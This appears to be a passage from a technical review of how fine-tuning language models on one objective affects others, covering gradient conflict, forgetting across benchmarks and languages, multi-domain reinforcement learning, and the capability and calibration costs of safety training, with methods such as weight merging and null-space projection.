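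Three of the eight second-stage updates were Pareto improvements over the previous model with no tolerance, and one of those three qualified by a gain of only three pairs in a thousand. The count also depends on the score. The sixth run is also a Pareto improvement if the score is the average strength of the preference. None of the eight qualifies when each pair is judged separately. Even in the best run, the model's preference for the right answer did not strengthen on 19% of the old objective's pairs.

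The cosines did not predict these drops, and the run with the most favorable cosine had the second-largest one. When a small step lowers the new loss, it raises the old loss by the size of that decrease times −cos φ · |g_old|/|g_new|. With gradients of equal length and a cosine of −0.007, the old loss rises by 0.7% of the decrease in the new loss, far too little to explain a drop of 10.7 points.

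Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause. They suggest several others, including gradual drift and the absence of the old data. Because of curvature, such drift could do harm even at right angles to the old gradient, and the harm would grow with the square of the distance. Their evidence is limited because they measured only the LoRA weights, at five to eight points in each run.

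A cosine near zero also doesn't show that two objectives are unrelated. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 over all of a model's weights even where correlations were significant. Two random directions among the 84 million weights that Bhandari and colleagues trained would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.0001, so even −0.007 is some sixty times the magnitude that chance would usually produce. This comparison is rough because real gradients are less evenly spread than random vectors.

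### A network wide enough for every task

Larger models might reduce conflict because they have more capacity for each task. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analyze this idea for networks in which all tasks share a layer of hidden units. Each task also has its own *head*, a set of weights that turns the hidden units' values into an answer.

A linear network with one hidden unit has to trade off two tasks whose target vectors are at right angles. If the hidden unit captures a share cos²φ of the first target, it captures sin²φ of the second. The shares add up to one, so any gain on one task is a loss on the other. A second hidden unit removes the trade-off, and in general k hidden units are enough for k tasks to reach their best linear fits at the same time.

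For networks with ordinary nonlinear units, Hu and colleagues prove that n × k hidden units are enough to fit n training examples on each of k tasks exactly. They start from the known result that n hidden units can fit n examples of a single task. They then place k such networks side by side and give each task's output head zero weight on every network except its own. All the training losses are then zero, the lowest possible value, so the Pareto front is a single point. Any network of this width with a nonzero training loss therefore has a Pareto-improving update available, at least on the training losses.

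With a million examples on each of ten tasks, the proof uses a network with ten million hidden units, although fewer may be enough in practice. This network is just ten single-task networks stored together, with nothing shared between them, and the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

The theorem also requires each input to have only one label within a task, though the separate heads allow different tasks to have different labels for the same input. Ordinary text routinely breaks this condition because the same words can continue in many ways, so a language model's loss can't reach zero at any size.

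Without separate heads, differences between tasks become contradictions too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Small Towers Make Big Differences*, consider two tasks that share every weight and have target vectors Y₁ and Y₂. With squared-error losses, the best trade-offs satisfy

√L₁ + √L₂ = |Y₁ − Y₂|

however large the model is. If one task wants the answer 0 and the other wants 10, the two errors add up to at least 10. A chatbot is in this position when two users send it the same prompt but want different answers, unless something else in the input tells it who is asking.

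A network with zero training loss can still do badly on new data. Wang and colleagues trained networks of different depths on two artificial tasks made from sine waves. As they added task-specific layers, the Pareto front for test losses first improved and then got worse. They attribute the decline to excess capacity, which reduces the benefit of learning a shared representation. Royer and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When joint training beat specialists on test images, it generally didn't beat them on training images, so its advantage was better generalization.

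### Larger models in practice

Royer and colleagues trained vision models of several sizes on pairs of datasets. As the models grew, joint training tended to do better relative to training a specialist on each dataset. For some pairs, such as photos and sketches, joint training hurt performance in smaller models but improved it in larger ones. Other trade-offs persisted. On Taskonomy, several joint models beat the specialist at estimating depth, but none beat the specialist at labeling the objects in a scene.

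In their results for all six DomainNet domains, quadrupling the network's width with equal loss weights raised accuracy in every domain, by 1.1 to 2.7 points. Replacing the equal loss weights with automatically tuned ones raised average accuracy at both widths, but each time accuracy rose in four domains and fell in two. The larger network was a new model with a different number of parameters, though, so it isn't an option for a developer who wants to update an existing model.

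For language models, the best evidence comes from multilingual training. The *curse of multilinguality* is the finding that, in a model of fixed size, adding languages eventually lowers performance in each of them. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) studied it in *ATLAS* with 774 training runs on models of up to eight billion weights. As they added languages, loss rose relative to that of a model trained on one language, but it rose less in larger models.

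Longpre and colleagues also scored how pairs of languages affect each other in models with two billion weights, measuring 80 pairs directly and estimating the rest. A score of zero means that a model trained on equal parts of two languages needs twice as much text as a single-language model to reach the same loss, so the second language neither helps nor hurts. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. The typical pair therefore still interfered at this size, although many related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other.

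Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found no significant curse of multilinguality in models with three billion parameters. They kept the amount of English text at 40 billion tokens and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language's share matched its share of the source data, the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 other languages. When rare languages got a larger share, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707. These losses are for English only. The other languages shared a fixed 60 billion tokens, so each got fewer on average as more were added.

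Another of their experiments separates a shortage of capacity from a shortage of data. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens in 30 languages, raising the proportion of English above about half worsened the loss on the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English to them, the loss on those languages hardly changed, even with English at 60% of the mixture. The model had 1.1 billion weights in both cases, so the loss rose in the first case because the other languages had less data, not because the model lacked capacity for more English.

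### Three causes of conflict

Objectives can conflict because the model has too little capacity, because of the path training takes, or because no single output is best for all of them. These causes need different remedies, and only the last can rule out a joint improvement at every model size.

If objectives conflict because the model is too small, the conflict should ease as the model grows while the data for every objective stay the same. This happened with the languages in Longpre and colleagues' study and with the photos and sketches in Royer and colleagues' study. A developer who can't enlarge the model still faces the trade-off, because there may be no setting of the existing weights that serves every objective equally well.

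When objectives conflict because of the path training took, the same model can do better with different training. Foroutan and colleagues trained one model on English alone for the first quarter of the run and then on all languages. The loss on English rose when the other languages were added, then later recovered. An update that ended soon after the switch would have failed a Pareto test, but a longer one might have passed.

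Whether an update improves both objectives also depends on how the gradients are weighted. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. When the two objectives had unequal weights, ordinary weighted training generally improved the favored one at the expense of the other. Their method, which adjusts each update toward the objective that would gain least, improved both on the same data.

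The same dataset has about 93,000 pairs of summaries. In 60% of them, people preferred the longer summary, so the two objectives rank the pair in opposite ways. On such a pair, making the model favor one summary more strongly lowers one DPO loss and raises the other, whatever the model's size.

Both average losses can still fall. At the start of DPO training, swapping the preferred and rejected answers exactly reverses a pair's gradient. Let *a* be the average gradient from the pairs where quality and brevity agree, and *b* the average from the disputed pairs, as scored for quality. The two objectives' gradients are then

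g_quality = 0.4a + 0.6b

g_brevity = 0.4a − 0.6b.

When the two objectives' gradients are averaged, the disputed pairs cancel, leaving 0.4a. A small step against this average lowers both losses as long as |a·b| is less than two-thirds of |a|², so that what the model learns from the agreed pairs doesn't carry over too strongly to the disputed ones. The step is a strict Pareto improvement if each objective is scored by its average loss, but if the objectives are scored pair by pair, it harms one of them on every disputed pair where it changes the model's preference.

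## Fine-tuning on some tasks: how many others gain and how many lose

A gradient describes one small step, but a fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of them. To measure how a full run affects a model's other abilities, researchers score the model on many tasks, train it on one, and score it on all of them again. They call it *forgetting* when the model gets worse at something it could do before.

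### One benchmark in one language, 43 other scores

Dymkiewicz and colleagues did this for 396 updates, one for each pairing of nine models (0.5 to 8 billion weights) with 44 *cells*. A cell is one benchmark in one language. The four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of science (ARC-Challenge), everyday situations (HellaSwag), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (Global-MMLU), and each has the same questions in all eleven languages. Each update used at most 270 training examples. Each test had 400 questions, so a loss of one point means four fewer correct answers. The researchers ran each update with three random seeds and averaged the results.

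Scores outside the training cell rose by 0.89 points on average, but the gains and losses varied with how the tested cell was related to the training cell.

| Tested cell | Cells per update | Mean change | Scores that rose | Scores that fell by a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, other language | 10 | +1.25 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Other benchmark, same language | 3 | +0.81 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
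| Both different | 30 | +0.78 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

The median changes were smaller than these means, at +0.50 points for the same benchmark in another language and +0.17 in each of the other two rows. A minority of large gains pulled the means up.

Training on a related task made losses less common, but their frequency depended far more on the benchmark. When only the language changed, scores fell by a point or more in 0.1% of cases on TruthfulQA and 21.5% on Global-MMLU. Larger average gains did not reliably mean fewer losses. Spanish gained the most from training in another language (+2.13 points on average) but lost a point or more in 8.9% of cases, compared with 3.1% for Bengali, which gained the least (+0.60).

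Training on one benchmark often improved scores on another, but not the reverse. Global-MMLU scores rose by 2.6 to 3.1 points on average when a model was trained on any of the other benchmarks in the same language, while training on Global-MMLU barely improved the others. Training on TruthfulQA, by contrast, helped the other benchmarks most, but its own score fell by 0.1 points on average when a model was trained on another benchmark.

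### From single scores to whole updates

How many updates avoided every loss depends on how the losses cluster. If they were independent, an update would avoid a one-point loss in all 43 cells with probability

0.929¹⁰ × 0.886³ × 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.017.

That is 1.7%, or about seven of the 396 updates. But the rates alone allow almost any answer. If the same 11.4% of updates caused all the losses, the other 88.6% would harm nothing, whereas if the losses were spread as evenly as possible, every update would harm at least one cell.

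Losses probably cluster in certain updates. All 43 scores depend on the same change to the weights, and the questions are the same in every language, so an update that weakens the knowledge behind a question will likely make the model get that question wrong in several languages. The more the losses cluster, the more updates have none.

The published rates show part of this clustering. If every update had a harm rate of 7.1% in the ten cells with the same benchmark, 48% of updates would avoid a one-point loss in all ten. With each benchmark's own rate, the share is 99% for updates trained on TruthfulQA, 79% for ARC-Challenge, 63% for HellaSwag and 9% for Global-MMLU, an average of 63%. This correction alone raises the overall estimate from 1.7% to 2.2%.

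If all the languages of a benchmark always crossed the one-point line together, an update would face four risks instead of 43, and about 68% of updates would avoid them all. That figure is a rough ceiling, because real scores are much less synchronized. Languages that always crossed together would have the same harm rate, but the rates for a change of language range from 3.1% for Bengali to 11.1% for French. Such differences also slightly lower the chance that an update avoids every harm, because unequal risks within an update are harder to avoid than equal risks with the same average. Two risks of 10% leave an 81% chance of avoiding both, while risks of 0% and 20% leave 80%.

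The true share is therefore probably above 1.7% and well below 68%. Dymkiewicz and colleagues don't report the joint count in their paper, but they released the change in every cell, which is enough to compute the share.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B nine times with LoRA, each time on one dataset, and scored every version on ten tests. Leaving out the test that matches each version's training data, their published table gives 81 comparisons with the original model. The score fell in 31 of them, including 17 where it fell by a point or more.

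Every update caused at least one loss. With a tolerance of just under a point, three of the nine caused none: those trained on toxic text detection, Flipkart product reviews and IMDB film reviews. If losses were independent, a harm rate of 17 in 81 would leave only 12% of updates, or about one in nine, without a loss. Nine updates are too few to measure the correlation, but more of them avoided losses than independence predicts, as would happen if losses cluster in the same updates.

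Some of the changes in this table probably have little to do with ability. After training on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the Flipkart reviews dropped from 63.55% to 5.85%. About 5% of those reviews are neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score about the same. The model seems to have learned to favor certain labels. Gains can also have little to do with ability. Training on toxic text raised the Flipkart score to 83.9%, but 81% of the reviews are positive, so always answering "positive" would score nearly as high.

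Training on one task also sometimes lowered accuracy on another task with the same topic. Training on Amazon product reviews lowered accuracy on Flipkart product reviews by 23.6 points, while training on film reviews raised it by 22 points. The Amazon task uses star ratings from one to five and the Flipkart task uses three labels, so datasets that look alike to a person can still teach the model different ways of answering.

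### Larger updates harm more

Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with LoRA additions of different ranks, using three models, two training benchmarks and three training languages. A higher rank gives the update more trainable parameters. The last column of the table applies the independence calculation to 43 cells. The real shares are probably higher, so the column is useful only for comparing ranks.

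| Rank | Mean change | Scores that fell by a point or more | Updates with no such loss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.49 | 3.8% | 19% |
| 16 | +0.64 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 32 | +0.82 | 7.7% | 3% |
| 64 | +0.93 | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| 128 | +0.92 | 18.8% | 0.01% |

Going from rank 8 to rank 64 nearly doubled the average gain and more than tripled the harm rate. Rank 128 increased the harm rate again but not the average gain. There were only 18 updates at each rank, but the harm rate rose with every increase in rank. The main experiment used rank 32, so its 1.7% reflects the researchers' chosen compromise between gain and harm. A developer who cares mostly about avoiding losses would choose a lower rank and accept a smaller average gain.

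On the same subset, full fine-tuning produced almost the same average change as LoRA, but the two methods moved a given score in the same direction in only about 67% of cells. The overall balance of gains and losses may therefore carry over from one training method to another, even though the scores that fall often differ.

### Helping in one direction and hurting in the other

Siboni and Rostami (2026) studied the choice of training tasks in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, using 751 fine-tuning runs on models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They turned 110 neuroscience papers into eight kinds of exercise, including definitions, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of a study's methods. In the runs that measured transfer, they divided 6,000 training examples equally among some of these kinds and tested the model on a kind it hadn't trained on.

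For each tested kind, they fitted the equation

accuracy = μ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

where z₁ is 1 if the first kind of exercise is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for the others. They then subtracted the average β from each β. The result, which they call a *transfer map*, gives the change in accuracy when one kind of exercise replaces an average one.

On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, while fine-tuning on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Such clear reversals occurred in only three of the 28 task pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. In about half of the pairs, though, the effects in the two directions differed by more than the statistical uncertainty.

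One harmful kind of training data could cancel most of the gains from the others. Training on critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points. Training on all seven other kinds in equal parts raised the multi-hop score only from 20% to 22%. Without the critiques and the two kinds of multiple-choice question, the score reached 34%.

There is good evidence that such a selection works, because Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before running the tests. The mixtures they selected beat the equal mixture in 17 of 20 comparisons, including 11 of the 12 where they applied a selection made for the 32-billion-weight model to smaller models. One weakness is that a program scored the written answers by their similarity to answers from another language model, GPT-5-mini.

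However, this is evidence about training for one task, and only weak evidence about avoiding losses. A negative number in the map means that a kind of exercise is worse than average, but it may still be better than no training. On multi-hop questions, for example, mixtures with a single kind of exercise averaged 24.7%, compared with 20% for the model before fine-tuning.

On the other tasks, the selected mixtures scored an average of 2.4 points below the equal mixture. Siboni and Rostami chose each mixture for a single target. To avoid a loss on any task, a developer would have to consider all the tasks when choosing a mixture.

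### Reinforcement learning in several domains

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, joint gains can be much more common. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain: mathematics, science, logic problems about truth-tellers and liars, and assorted puzzles. They tested each model in all four domains, and all 16 scores rose, so every update was a strict Pareto improvement over the starting model.

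The gains were uneven. Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whichever domain the model trained on. Logic scores rose by 77 points after training on logic but by 4 to 13 after training on another domain. Puzzle scores rose by 27 points after training on puzzles and by 2 to 4 after training on another domain.

The starting point makes this result less impressive. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet learned to follow instructions, and it initially scored about 10% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Much of the early improvement must therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form, which helps on every test. Even after training on mathematics, its GPQA score was only 19.6%.

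*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) is a harder test because its reinforcement learning started from a model already fine-tuned on 14 million examples of mathematics, code, science, conversation and tool use. The researchers trained seven models from it: five specialists, one model on all five domains together, and one by *distillation*, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' predictions on them. The table compares all seven with the starting model on nine benchmarks and eight checking scores, which measure how well a model judges its own answers, either from the final answer alone or with the reasoning.

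| Training | Benchmarks that rose (of 9) | Lowest change | Checking scores that rose (of 8) | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 | +0.3 | 4 | −17.2 |
| Coding | 8 | −0.7 | 3 | −8.9 |
| Science | 7 | −0.6 | 5 | −5.8 |
| Following instructions | 9 | +0.5 | 3 | −10.7 |
| Tool use | 9 | +0.2 | 8 | +3.5 |
| All five, mixed | 9 | +1.4 | 2 | −44.8 |
| Distilled from the specialists | 9 | +1.5 | 4 | −5.8 |

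On the benchmarks alone, five of the seven updates are Pareto improvements if no loss is allowed, and all seven are if losses of up to one point are allowed. When the checking scores also count as objectives, only the model trained on tool use is still a Pareto improvement, with gains on all 17 scores. The researchers suggest that practice with tools teaches a model to monitor its own steps, because it has to react to what each tool returns.

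The largest loss was in the mixed model's score for judging its own attempts to follow instructions when it could see the reasoning behind them, which fell from 72.3 to 27.5. The reasoning often states a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and a model that reads the plan can miss that the answer didn't follow it. The mixed model improved on all nine benchmarks, so a developer who tested only those would not have seen this loss.

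Using the specialist for the relevant domain as the baseline changes the count again, with the mixed model ahead on six of the nine benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, for instance, it averaged 73.4%, compared with 70.4% for the mathematics specialist. It trailed the coding specialist by about two points on both coding tests and the science specialist by a marginal amount on GPQA, but it scored far higher than the starting model on all three.

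### The same data can move two models in opposite directions

Training that improves several tasks in one model may make some of them worse in another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same 48,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions caused broader forgetting than reinforcement learning and lowered Gemma's scores on every task outside mathematics.

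Cheng and colleagues propose an explanation in which a model first selects a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model favor strategies that worked on the training problems. Let S be the set of strategies that training favors and M the set that works on some new task. In a simplified version of their theory, the chance of choosing a strategy that works changes from π₀(M) to

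π₀(S and M) / π₀(S),

where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities.

Suppose a model has four strategies, and either the second or the third solves a new task. Training makes the model use only the first two, in the same ratio as before. If it originally used the four strategies 10%, 30%, 10% and 50% of the time, its success rate on the new task would rise from 40% to 75% (30/40). If it originally used them 30%, 10%, 40% and 20% of the time, its success rate would fall from 50% to 25% (10/40). The training data and the task are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of how often the model originally used each strategy.

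Some evidence supports this account. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training and found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not, so Qwen may simply have had more left to gain.

Siboni and Rostami, by contrast, found that transfer depended mostly on the data. Their maps for the Qwen and Mistral models correlated at 0.88. Both findings can hold, because the map leaves out the average effect of training. Two models' maps can rank exercises similarly even if training as a whole helps one model and harms the other. A developer may therefore be able to use another model's map to choose data, but not to show that the resulting update causes no losses.

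### When a second domain follows the first

Yang and colleagues also trained each of their single-domain models on a second domain. The table shows how much the first domain's score changed from just before this second stage to just after it.

| First domain | Then mathematics | Then science | Then logic | Then puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | +0.5 | −0.6 | −4.0 |
| Science | −12.9 | – | −0.8 | −0.8 |
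| Logic | −2.1 | −5.1 | – | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.3 | – |

The score on the first domain fell in nine of the 12 cases, and in five of them by more than a point. No score had fallen in the first stage, which used the same model family, method and data. The second stage differed because it started from a model that had already learned one of the domains well and so could get worse at it. Safety training that follows capability training also starts from a model with skills it could lose.

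The order in which a model is trained on two tasks can determine whether performance on either one gets worse. Training on mathematics and then science left mathematics slightly better than before and brought science to 40.8%, above the 38.3% of a science specialist. In the reverse order, science fell to 25.4%, and mathematics reached only 77.8%, five points below a mathematics specialist.

Overwriting old skills can't be the whole explanation, because earlier training also interfered with later learning. A model trained only on logic scored 88.1% on it. The score was 80.5% when the model trained on science before logic, and 63.8% when it trained on science and then mathematics before logic. Yang and colleagues don't offer a mechanism for these effects.

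In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on a different kind of task, and that the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks relied on more of the same parts of the model. They studied sentiment classification, question answering and translation in four models with up to seven billion weights. To estimate which parts matter for a task, they replaced the signals that pass between parts with signals from a damaged input, such as a review with its emotional words masked out.

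A correlation like this could have other causes, so a further experiment tested the effect of the shared parts directly. Freezing the parts that two tasks shared and training only the rest on the first task recovered some of the lost performance on the second. The shared parts are therefore a cause of the interference, though not the only one. A developer who uses this as a fix must know in advance which tasks to protect, and the frozen parts are no longer available for learning the new task.

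### Training together and merging afterward

Mixing the domains from the start avoided most of the damage in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4% on logic and 40.0% on science, compared with 88.1% and 38.3% for the specialists, but its mathematics score of 80.4% was below the specialist's 82.8%. With puzzles instead of logic, the mixed model again beat the specialists on science and puzzles and scored about three points lower on mathematics.

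A developer who already has separate specialists can combine their weights without further training. *To Mix or To Merge* compares six ways to do this, and all six scored higher than the starting model on all nine benchmarks. Even plain averaging of the five specialists' weights did so, although it lost much of what they had learned. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the averaged model scored 40.8%, compared with 38.4% for the starting model and 59.5% for the specialist. Methods that discard small or contradictory changes before combining the rest kept more of the gains.

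Merging weights also harmed checking much less than mixed training did. Seven of the eight checking scores were higher than in the starting model, while the score for judging science answers with the reasoning in view fell from 73.4 to 61.1. These results are the best evidence that a developer can combine gains from several domains with few losses. However, they come from a single four-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning could still improve a lot in every domain.

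## The alignment tax: whether safety and preference training must cost capability

An *alignment tax* is capability that a model loses when developers train it to be safer or to follow human preferences. Safety training usually comes late, when the model already has skills to lose, as in the second training stages of Yang and colleagues' experiments.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that alignment training reduced the capabilities of small models, while large models lost little or even improved. When Ouyang et al. (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, its scores on some standard language benchmarks fell. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text reversed part of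 the drop. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) found that averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off between alignment and capability among the methods compared.

### Refusals and reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the capability loss in three 32-billion-weight models that reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the DirectRefusal dataset, a short fixed thought precedes every refusal, while in SafeChain the model reasons at length first. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B, and its last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that drew a harmful answer.

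| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8% |

They tested the other two models only on GPQA, and both datasets lowered both models' scores. In total, capability fell in all ten comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training.

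These losses are weak evidence that safety training must reduce capability this much. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored lower on all three tests than the Qwen model it was built from, which had not yet been trained to reason. The dataset's short, fixed thoughts probably taught the model to stop reasoning, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. Neither dataset included ordinary problems that could have helped preserve the model's reasoning skill.

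The smallest loss, one point on GPQA, came from training a DeepSeek model on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain text, which would fit the earlier finding that training does less damage when it uses text to which the starting model already assigns high probability. But the safety gain was small too, with the share of harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. On the third model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points without improving safety, as the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

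### Lost calibration, and merging to recover it

Preference training can damage a model's calibration as well as its accuracy. A model is well *calibrated* if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To compute the *expected calibration error*, researchers group a model's answers by the probability it gave them, take the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

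*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pretrained Gemma and Qwen models with their instruction-tuned versions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, accuracy rose in three models and fell in four. Calibration error rose in all seven, for instance from 0.04 to 0.48 in Gemma-3-27B. On GPQA, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% after instruction tuning, although accuracy hardly changed.

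They then merged each pair of models. In the simplest version, the merged weights are

θ = (1 − λ) θ_pretrained + λ θ_instruct,

so λ = 0 gives the pretrained model and λ = 1 the instruction-tuned one. Their main results use a variant that follows an arc instead of a straight line. These are the scores for Gemma-3-27B.

| | Pretrained | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
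| MMLU-Pro | 49.4 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| GPQA | 35.0 | 37.4 | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 61.7 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.2 |
| MATH, hardest level | 24.9 | 52.6 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 20.3 | 51.9 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The merge at λ = 0.9 beats both parents on three tests, ties with the instruction-tuned parent on mathematics and is better calibrated than that parent. Only a three-point loss on IFEval keeps it from being a Pareto improvement over the instruction-tuned parent. No merged model in the study matched its instruction-tuned parent on IFEval. Hu and colleagues use "Pareto-superior" to describe their merged models' accuracy and calibration on particular benchmarks.

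Merging can also undo safety training. Hu and colleagues measured the safety of the smaller Gemma-3-12B with ToxiGen, a test of toxic output. The instruction-tuned model scored 86.4, and moving it a tenth of the way back toward the pretrained model cut the score to 58.2.

Merging looks much better when the baseline is the pretrained model. Full instruction tuning of Gemma-3-27B lowered its MMLU-Pro score by 1.6 points, so it was not a Pareto improvement even on accuracy. But all nine merges along the arc between the pretrained and tuned models, from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.9, beat the pretrained model on all five accuracy tests. If calibration also counts as an objective, none of the nine is a Pareto improvement, because calibration error on MMLU-Pro had already doubled at λ = 0.1.

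### Protecting the signals behind old skills

Some newer methods try to avoid the tax by removing the part of each safety update that would disturb other abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) does this separately for each weight matrix.

Let W be one of the matrices, and let the columns of K be the signals that reach it when the model processes general-purpose text. The matrix turns these signals into WK. If safety training adds a change Δ, the output on the same text becomes

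(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK,

which is the same as before if ΔK = 0. Changes with this property are in the *null space* of K.

NSPO runs 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and records the resulting signals in a matrix K. It then computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of signals, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the recorded signals use that direction. NSPO keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix Û. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning on safety prompts alone, multiplying the gradient by ÛÛᵀ at every step to remove the part that would act on heavily used directions. The projected gradient still improves safety to first order unless it is zero, because its inner product with the original gradient equals its own squared length.

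This protection is approximate. The eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the cutoff allows some changes that affect how the model processes the recorded text. For text unlike the 1,000 examples, the model may also rely on directions that NSPO allows to change.

Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on two models with seven safety benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell on every benchmark for both models. They also measured changes in capability.

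| Benchmark | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | −0.71 | −0.04 |
| AlpacaEval (everyday instructions) | −2.92 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.98 | +0.31 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | −0.45 | +0.25 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | −0.70 | +1.20 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +0.06 | −0.02 |

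Five of seven scores fell for Llama and three of seven for Qwen. The abstract's claim of better safety "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks" is therefore not strictly true of either model, though it is nearly true of Qwen. If drops of up to 0.05 points are ignored, the Qwen update is a Pareto improvement across all 14 benchmarks. The Llama update would be one only if drops of almost three points were ignored. None of the 14 benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

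Protecting more of a model's general capability can also reduce how much safety it gains. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general-purpose examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their capability but gained less safety, because a larger sample leaves a smaller null space. A comparison of capability scores would miss this loss.

### Protecting gradients instead

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply a similar idea to gradients. Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples about truthfulness, using 200 examples of each. It converts the two gradients into perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length one, and subtracts the matching parts from the safety gradient g:

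g̃ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂.

A small step against g̃ leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. Of all directions that do so, −g̃ lowers the safety loss fastest. Since the gradients change as the model trains, OGPSA recomputes u₁ and u₂ every five steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO, and with one after the other. They scored each result on four safety benchmarks and six others, so each method has six runs and 60 scores to compare with the starting models.

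| Method | Scores that fell (of 60) | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 37 | 26.1 |
| LoRA | 39 | 50.5 |
| Merging with the starting model | 34 | 9.5 |
| Mixing in general-purpose data | 29 | 25.5 |
| OGPSA | 23 | 14.0 |

OGPSA had the fewest losses, but all 30 runs lowered at least three of their ten scores. DPO on Qwen with general-purpose data mixed in came closest to a Pareto improvement, with no score falling by more than 2.1 points. But it raised the score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, only from 44.8 to 46.9. OGPSA raised that score to 72.6 in the same setting, and its largest loss was 3.5 points.

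For Qwen after both stages of training, Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 42.74% with OGPSA, although five of the ten scores in that average fell. The figure is the mean of ten percentage changes, and nearly 30 of the 42.74 points come from a single safety benchmark, WildChat, where the score rose from 16.0 to 63.6.

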